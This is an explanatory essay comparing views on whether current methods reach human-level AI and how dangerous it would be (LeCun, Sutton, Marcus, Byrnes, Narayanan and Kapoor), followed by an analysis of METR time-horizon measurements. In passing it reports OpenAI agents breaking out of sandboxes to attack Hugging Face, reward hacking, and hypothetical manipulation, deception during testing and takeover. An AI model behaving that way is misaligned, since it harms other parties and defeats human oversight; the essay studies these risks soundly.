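Other results are more preliminary. *From Generation to Simulation* notes that a version of JEPA that represents several possible futures, rather than one, has worked only in theory and in toy experiments. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) says papers from LeCun's circle in late May support the design's aim but also show that current models remain brittle.

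*Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, as expecting to need about a year to develop the first technology it could use in a product. LeCun said at Brown that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence. The lack of a product in late 2026 therefore doesn't count against the idea. But no JEPA system has yet shown anything like an LLM's ability in mathematics or programming, and the claim that this design leads to human-level intelligence is still a prediction.

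Generative models of the physical world have kept improving. World Labs reports that Atlas beats specialised models at reconstructing 3D scenes and gets better with more computing power. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that the idea of a generative model fails in the real world. He could reply that producing convincing scenes is different from choosing good actions in them, and the company's results so far are mostly about scenes.

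### Learning from the consequences of one's own actions

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that a learner has a goal, acts, sees what happens and adjusts. An LLM does none of this in pretraining. It learns to predict what a person would write next, and gets no feedback on whether following that person's advice would have worked. Sutton said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that such a model can predict what people would say but not what will happen.

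Richard Sutton thinks that systems which learn from experience will overtake LLMs, although people often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in favour of LLMs. *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods which use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Supporters of LLMs see themselves as following that advice, but Sutton thinks LLMs also rely on human knowledge, in the form of a very large but finite stock of human writing.

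The history of computer Go gives him some support. DeepMind's first AlphaGo got a useful start by imitating human experts' games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did better without imitation. It learned only by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can play millions of games and can always determine who won.

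Capability forecasters can reply that AI companies already add the missing step, because a model that gets a reward when its program passes the tests is learning from the consequences of its own actions. Sutton and David Silver themselves use such a system, DeepMind's AlphaProof, as an example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

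Sutton's remaining objection is narrower but still serious. The trial and error happens during training, on tasks the developers chose and with rewards they designed. Once the model is in use, its weights normally don't change, so it doesn't learn from its successes and mistakes the way a person does in a new job. It also has little to learn from when nobody can check the result of a task quickly.

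Sutton criticises how developers train the network rather than the transformer itself, and a network that learned continually from experience might satisfy him whatever its internal design. He would also give reinforcement learning a much larger role than LeCun would. LeCun thinks a machine should learn mostly by watching and predicting, and has compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake, because a reward contains so little information.

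### Rules and generalisation

Marcus's main argument, which he has made since the 1990s, is that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data and poorly on cases that differ from it, even when the underlying rule is simple. He thinks they need explicit symbols, which can stand for anything, and rules that apply to whatever the symbols stand for.

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus describes an early experiment in which he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, so that the right output for 1010 was 1010. Every number in the training set was even, so its last digit was 0. When he then gave the network an odd number, such as 1111, it tended to output 1110. Each output unit had learned separately, and the unit for the last digit had never needed to produce anything but 0. A person who saw the same examples would usually conclude that the rule is "copy the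 input" and apply it to any number.

Babies seem to find such rules easily. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up syllables in a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga". The babies then paid more attention to "wo fe fe", which broke the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which kept it. They could not have been relying on the sounds themselves, because they hadn't heard these syllables earlier in the experiment.

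The copying failure doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because attention lets the model reuse a word from elsewhere in a text, and the model applies the same weights at every position. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described circuits inside transformers that copy this way, even with random sequences. An LLM can also easily use an invented name correctly throughout a story. So a network can learn something that works like a variable without anyone building one in, although that doesn't show it will learn every rule this way.

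LeCun argues that developers improve an LLM by giving it expert answers to common questions, but that there is no end to the questions people might ask. When someone asks an unusual version, a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". Marcus and LeCun agree that LLMs fail in this way but disagree about how to fix it. LeCun wants the machine to reason with continuous embeddings rather than search through language or other discrete symbols.

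It is also difficult to say what now counts as "beyond the training data". When a network was trained only on even numbers, everybody could agree that 1111 was outside its data. With 30 trillion tokens, a critic can nearly always suggest that a model succeeded because the data contained something similar, or failed because it didn't. Mathematics gives the clearest test, since the proof of an open problem cannot be in the data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician produced with Claude in November 2026 therefore rules out the strong claim that LLMs only repeat their training data. LeCun came close to making that claim in 2024, when he told TIME that LLMs "can't invent new things".

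It is still defensible to make the weaker claim that models generalise well on tasks where they can practise against an automatic checker and unreliably on others. Marcus would add that a model working with a proof checker is already partly the hybrid of networks and symbols that he recommends. But the weaker claim can be tested only if he or someone else specifies in advance how different a task must be before the model should fail.

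### The abilities most often called missing

Critics who disagree about theory tend to name the same few missing abilities. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning. Others put more weight on continual learning and learning from few examples.

**Continual learning** means getting better at something by doing it, and keeping the improvement. A model can use new information while that information is in the text it is processing, but this does not change its weights. The simple solution would be to keep training it on each day's work, but a network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Harnesses get around this by saving notes, one of the workarounds that Kokotajlo thinks may be enough. Notes work well for facts, but it is less clear that they work for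 skills, since a person can read a great deal about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one.

LLMs seem furthest behind people at **learning from few examples**. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while an LLM trains on at least 200,000 times as much language. A model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but only after this enormous pretraining. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this ability with unfamiliar rules.

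This argument does not fit well with LeCun's calculation. If a four-year-old has already taken in as much data as the largest LLM, children are not learning from little data. The 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has also spent 17 years learning how objects move. LeCun can reconcile the two by saying that early experience builds a world model, which makes later learning quick. That is plausible, but supporters of LLMs say roughly the same about pretraining. The disagreement is then about which data gives the better foundation, and comparing word counts can't settle it.

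Of the critics' older statements, those about **long-range planning** have held up worst. In 2024 LeCun told TIME that LLMs couldn't plan anything they hadn't been trained on. He has also argued that small errors compound as an LLM writes, so long answers must go wrong. Since then, agents have built working applications over several hours without help, which takes at least some planning and correction of mistakes.

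LeCun's current argument is more careful. He said at Brown that almost no agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions is a bad and possibly dangerous method. This may not matter much for programming, where an agent can run its code, see the error and try again instead of predicting the result. But trial and error only works when mistakes are minor and reversible. Nobody would want an agent to learn to run a power plant that way, which helps explain why AMI Labs is aiming at industrial control, robotics and health care. If LeCun is right about planning, the limit should appear in those fields long before it appears in AI research done on a computer.

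### Why LeCun also rejects catastrophic risk

LeCun told Fortune in October that he had "zero concerns" about the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and similar incidents (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked them to do, and that the sandboxes that should have contained them were leaky and badly designed.

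His confidence comes partly from his low opinion of LLMs, but over the years he has given three other reasons for it, which depend on the architecture to different degrees.

One of LeCun's arguments is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He told TIME that some people have this desire because humans evolved as a social species with a hierarchy. Orangutans, which are mostly solitary, do not have it, and the smartest people are not usually the ones in charge. AI did not evolve in this way, and he thinks it would be stupid to build such a drive into it. This argument does not depend on architecture, so if it is true, it applies equally to an LLM and a JEPA.

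The reply is that an AI could take over without any desire to dominate, because money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal. The machine in Bostrom's story converts the solar system into hardware only to prove a theorem. LeCun also claims that "we set their goals", which would answer this objection if developers could do so reliably. But training has already produced models that seek a high score instead of the result their developers wanted. And if the agents in July really did exactly what people had asked, obedience was not enough to prevent an attack on another company.

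His second reason does depend on architecture. He wants AI to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", as his 2024 slides put it. A JEPA-based system would choose actions by minimising a cost, and engineers could add guardrails to that cost so that the system rejects any plan that breaks them. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes his claim that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This would be an advantage over LLMs, because training makes their bad behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. People might also be able to inspect a plan before the machine carries it out.

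However, a guardrail such as "Do not harm people" would have to be written as a formula that applies to embeddings, which are lists of unlabeled numbers. The encoder learns to drop details that don't help it predict, and it could drop some that the guardrail needs. A planner that searches hard for the best-scoring plan will also tend to find any gap in the formula. A system that can only accomplish its goals is therefore no safer than those goals, and nobody has shown how to write safe ones for a machine that can do the work of a scientist.

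The guardrails also offer no protection from current systems. LeCun himself says that LLM agents aren't designed with them and mostly can't predict what their actions will do. If these agents turn out to be more capable than he expects, those shortcomings would be a reason to worry.

The third reason is that engineers make technology safe gradually. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun compares the level of risk to that of aeroplanes. He expects AI to reach the level of a rat and then a dog before it reaches human level, according to *Yann LeCun considère les craintes d'une "IA-pocalypse" ou d'une extinction de l'humanité*, an article on the French site Developpez. Engineers would then have many chances to find and fix problems while the machines were still weak.

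Architecture indirectly affects how much time there is to learn from accidents, because it affects the speed of progress. If LLMs are a dead end and the alternative takes decades, there is plenty of time. But if AI speeds up AI research, the later steps could come within months of each other, even if the final system is a JEPA. Learning from accidents also requires that people survive them and can still change the machine afterwards. The Developpez article objects to the comparison with aviation on these grounds, arguing that it may be impossible to unplug a system that is much more intelligent than people, has its own goals and can reach the internet.

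The July break-in can support either side. The damage was limited and better sandboxes are a known remedy, which is how gradual engineering is supposed to work. But LeCun also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, competent engineers could have prevented the break-in, but we should be less confident that these companies will prevent the next one.

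## Views that accept one claim and reject the other

Some researchers share LeCun's doubts about LLMs but not his lack of worry about catastrophe, and others do the reverse. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, agrees with LeCun that LLMs are a dead end. But according to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes puts the chance of doom at 90%.

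### A different design that would be more dangerous

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that LLMs will never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help, however much reinforcement learning and scaffolding developers add. People can do this, so he concludes that some algorithm can too. He thinks most of that algorithm is in the cortex, which repeats much the same circuit about 100 million times. He argues that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the human genome, and that people with this same design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He calls a machine that uses the brain's methods "brain-like AGI" and guesses that it is 5 to 25 years away.

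He expects what happens then to be much more abrupt than anything in *AI 2027*. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. Once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years for the same step. Tens of thousands of groups could then build such a system, so knowing what the giant data centres were running would help only a little. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs will help the researchers who want to replace LLMs, since those researchers don't like them either.

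The brain is proof that such an algorithm exists, but it is weak evidence for these numbers. A compact design can take a very long time to find, and Byrnes himself notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. He compared the search to the Riemann hypothesis, which in 2025 was a famous unsolved problem that might have an elegant solution. He also predicted that LLMs would help the search only in the way that earlier software tools have. A mathematician has since proved the hypothesis with an LLM, which makes that prediction harder to believe, and Byrnes's brain-like design could arrive sooner than he expected.

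His argument about danger in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) starts from where a system gets its abilities and doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Pretraining makes an LLM produce what a person would have written in a similar context, so an LLM does skilful things mainly because people do them. It also picks up human habits, including ordinary decency.

Byrnes illustrates this with admittedly made-up figures for a difficult proof. A network with random weights might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and one also trained with reinforcement learning with probability 30%. Pretraining then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

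A brain-like AGI would learn facts by watching people, but its reward function, not imitation, would determine its goals. In Byrnes's example, a man called Ahmed queues and gets ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but does not come to care about Ahmed or about queueing politely. Most people care about both because they have innate social drives. Engineers would have to write something equivalent into the machine's reward function, and Byrnes, who works on this problem, says nobody knows how. Without it, he expects the machine to manipulate people whenever that serves its goals and to act kindly only until it has a better option.

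LeCun would probably accept much of this description, but he sees single-minded pursuit of given objectives as a safety feature. In a reply to LeCun's proposal, Byrnes argues that the design has an unsolved alignment problem.

Byrnes thinks LLMs are also moving in this direction, as companies add more training that rewards success by any means. The Claude model that Anthropic trained on bad tasks fits his account fairly well. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, which may mean that the decency it had learned by imitation survived a lot of bad reinforcement. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse such requests, though, so imitation may not fully explain the refusal. A brain-like system would have no decency learned by imitation to counter bad reinforcement.

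### Risk with and without a new idea

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that we gain little safety even if AI needs a new idea to go further. AI companies are mostly content to scale up what they have because it still works. If it stopped working, they could all turn their researchers and money to finding a replacement at the same time, which would provide the effort needed to restart progress.

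This argument about timing depends on how far money and effort can speed up a discovery. It doesn't establish whether the replacement would be easier to control than an LLM. Someone who expects the new design to be safe, as LeCun does, could accept everything Alexander says about timing and welcome it.

Gary Marcus worries about AI systems already in use. In his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he argued that a mediocre AI can do serious harm if it is unreliable, widely used and connected to important systems. On this view, the poor generalisation he finds in LLMs is a source of risk rather than a reason to worry less.

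*More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) quotes Marcus's September 2026 response to a warning from Coxon, who had given a first-hand account of the thinking inside two leading AI companies. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but found the account plausible and called the companies' thought processes "dangerous". The article also reports his complaint that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to start.

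Unreliability limits some kinds of harm. A system that loses track during long tasks might wreck a company's database, but it would struggle to take control from humans. If AI became much more reliable, Marcus would have less reason to fear it and Christiano would have more.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, hold nearly the opposite view to Byrnes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect that its effects will take decades and that people will stay in control. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since their examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet.

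Narayanan and Kapoor's main distinction is between methods, applications and diffusion. LLMs are a method, and a coding assistant that uses one is an application. Diffusion happens as people and organisations adopt the application and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy.

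AI applications take time to develop because many can improve only through real-world use, where mistakes can cause harm. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than 20 years because each round had to be safe enough to try. Testing can also mislead developers. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate during development but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

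Diffusion takes longer still. Factory owners who swapped their steam engines for electric power gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Narayanan gave newer evidence in a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes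 it nearly useless for automation. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguishes these two cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's opinion of their argument, because it is about how AI is used. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, does not affect their claims about diffusion. This is reasonable, but it means that much of the evidence people argue about cannot test their view. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* mentions evidence that could, noting that Narayanan had said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

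Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor need a separate argument for their confidence that AI can be controlled, because slow adoption by businesses would not make a powerful system follow instructions. They don't expect AI to be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. For example, they predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If that is right, engineers can control AI with fairly ordinary methods, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs.

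They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that a machine that took an order to make paperclips too literally would fail at a minor job long before anyone trusted it with an important one. A machine that behaved well only during testing would not be caught this way. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it.

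### Where the comparison with electricity is weakest

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but not of safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) had similarly objected that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet.

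Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks. For instance, hospitals and power grids would get help finding their weaknesses, and suppliers would screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully. They prefer this to restricting powerful models because they think openly available models are only months behind the best ones. But they admit that the US government has done little about resilience so far, so their optimism about misuse relies on governments getting better at it.

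AI companies' own use of AI is a more serious problem for the comparison. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new model, but the company that trained it can start using it the same day, for research that happens largely on computers. The forecasters' feedback loop doesn't require anyone else to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence against that.

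Narayanan has shifted somewhat on recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 he and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to it. By July he was calling it achievable in the lab, and he now says their framework holds "unless and until" something like it causes a break with the past. He still expects it to improve mainly what a computer can check, such as speed, and to do much less for creativity. In August he and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which gives early evidence from two case studies.

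They also argue that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the remaining obstacles are outside the computer. A new medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients, and a smarter model can't make the patients respond faster. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon cure every disease, but a weaker reason to rule out a loss of control, since breaking into computers doesn't require a clinical trial.

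The guide says that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The July attack on Hugging Face is a clear counterexample, because it began in a test, with no customer involved. But better containment would probably have prevented it, and that is the kind of ordinary security Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

In his earlier essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander objects that evolution did not select people for forecasting, so he sees no reason to think they are anywhere near the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that training and tools, rather than biology, limit human forecasting, and that better AI will improve human forecasters too. But they concede that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If the same becomes true of other kinds of work, people with AI will keep up with AI only by doing what it suggests,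 and they will have little real control.

### What both groups signed

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement. The most important is that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", but that the result will not be normal if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. The statement defines strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, cooperate and work independently at least as well as top humans.

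They also agreed that AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They want independent auditors to test the most advanced models and governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They think that current AI should not control critical systems and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

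That last recommendation makes sense even though Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, because they differ from *AI 2027* mainly about how long the precautions will work. *AI 2027* predicts that controls other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to hold.

The groups also disagree about how strong AGI could be developed. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can develop it in a lab, for example by scaling up LLMs. They think it would need a long exchange with the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

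The agreement about the near future didn't last long. Everyone who signed thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave roughly even odds that TED-AI, a very similar milestone, would arrive before 2028. The Riemann proof also makes the prediction about science look doubtful, although a mathematician worked on it with Claude. The policy recommendations should be less affected, since few depend on a date.

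In the table, the first column asks about human-level ability at nearly all cognitive work.

| View | Can current methods get there? | When could AI get there? | Would it be hard to control? | Could the result be catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* writers | Yes, by automating AI research | Possibly before 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Alexander | Perhaps, but little depends on it | A new idea would add little delay | Yes | Yes |
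| Byrnes | No | Probably 5–25 years from 2025, with a brain-like design | Yes, more than LLMs | Yes, 90% likely |
| Marcus | No | Later than the companies expect | Unreliable systems already are | Serious harm is plausible, extinction soon is not |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not in the lab alone | Too far off to predict usefully | No, if institutions do their part | Misuse could be; misalignment is speculative |
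| LeCun | No, or only slowly | After a few conceptual breakthroughs | No, with the right design | No |

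## What measured trends in capability show

The forecasters' dates and Naam's objection to them are both based on METR's time horizons. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a large number of passes and failures, and several choices in that process affect the result.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts by measuring how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used about 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Making a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

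The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and being quick. METR discarded their failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person would not skew the average. Each AI model tried every task about eight times with the same tools as the people, and a program scored each attempt.

The last step is a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success, p, to the logarithm of the human time, t. It can take this form:

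p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual record most likely. When the task length t equals h, the probability of success p is 50% whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it would pass about half of tasks that long. Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, a quarter of that length. This puts β, the steepness of the logistic curve relating success rate to the natural log of task length, very close to 1. On that curve, the model would pass about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, or about four hours.

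For some later models, the success rate falls much more gradually as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Its time horizon was nearly five times as long as Sonnet's at 50% but less than twice as long at 80%. People who quote different thresholds can therefore disagree about how far AI has come, even when they are discussing the same model.

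A 27-hour horizon means that METR estimates a model would succeed at about half of the tasks that take human experts 27 hours, however long the model itself takes. The model doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each of those tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of system-task pairs should have given the same result every time, but 83% did.

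At least in METR's suite, a model usually either can do a particular task or can't. This partly answers Narayanan's question about whether agents fail on the same tasks each time, and it counts somewhat against the simple theory that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute of work. Trying again therefore helps less than one might hope, and a user still has to find out which tasks the model can't do.

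### From one hour to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Among models from 2024 alone, it doubled about every 104 days, but there were too few of them to show whether the pace had really changed.

METR (2026) revised the task suite in January and acknowledged that the revision slightly changed what a time horizon measures, because it had no rigid rules for choosing tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new estimates, put growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, or one doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

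In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on tasks that are still largely software. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

The pace of progress can only be measured on models that attempt the same tasks, and this figure comes from different tasks than earlier ones, so comparing them cannot show whether progress has slowed. On the previous suite, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in March 2026. Going from 12 hours to 27 is only a little more than one doubling, which would be a dramatic slowdown over eight months if both estimates came from the same tasks.

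METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement, and the results were much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's employees considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

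Designing good evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job, so this result is directly relevant to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher. It is also consistent with reinforcement learning's dependence on quick checks, since it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works.

However, a score of zero is weak evidence about whether models are improving, because they could go from hopeless to nearly good enough without producing a single evaluation that METR's staff would use. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on the tasks that are hard to score, which suggests that models fail more because their work is still below the required standard than because they have made no progress.

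### How far to trust the numbers

Some of the human times are estimates. In the 2025 suite, METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 of 169 tasks because nobody had completed them under timed conditions. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the later suite, or about 66, had an expert's estimate in place of a usable measurement.

In a March note, METR (2026) compared such estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for timed attempts by one person. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably somewhat shorter than they look, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

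A model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

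The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because this removed a few machine learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. The model's true horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

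Even an uncertainty that large affects the trend less than it affects the horizons themselves. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each version, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

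ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, it would have recorded shorter times for those tasks than an average professional would need, and growth would look slower than it is. The exaggerated lengths of the longest tasks make growth look faster, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised METR's care in building the tasks but objected to measuring difficulty by human time. A task that takes a person an hour may be trivial or impossible for a machine. This objection is weaker for METR's software tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. It has more support outside software. Nguyen and Fithian point to studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly on video understanding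 tasks and on a broad range of economically useful work.

They also found that, in METR's own suite, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small gain in ability, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, took a much larger gain. The two increases look identical on METR's chart. Nobody can say in advance whether difficulty will level off again or rise steeply among tasks of 100 or 300 hours.

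In the most sweeping criticism, *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR had listed many of the problems itself. A program can score every task in the 2025 suite, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake.

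Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by checking their longer tasks for 16 features of messy real work, such as a scarce resource or a novel situation. The average task had about 3 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, but success rose over time about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

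That is fairly good evidence against Witkin's strongest claim, because it shows the trend extends beyond the cleanest puzzles. It provides little evidence about tasks with 12 messy features, since the data included none.

### How OpenAI's agents do at work

AI companies have better access to messy work, and in 2026 some of them began to publish figures on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

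Results vary widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) report several other rates. The table below includes both broad categories and specific tasks, so some rows may overlap.

| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
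|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

This order does not match how easily a computer can check each kind of work. Serving code comes last even though it either works or doesn't, while communication comes third despite having no automatic test. Task length may explain part of the order, since checking a training run could take a few minutes and changing the serving system most of a day. Context may also matter, because an engineer who works on the serving system knows a great deal that the task description leaves out, and METR designs its tasks to need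 as little of this knowledge as possible.

TechRadar reports that agents' work can appear complete but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The company's specialists said that humans still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who work on pretraining said they had developed solutions jointly with its agent Codex.

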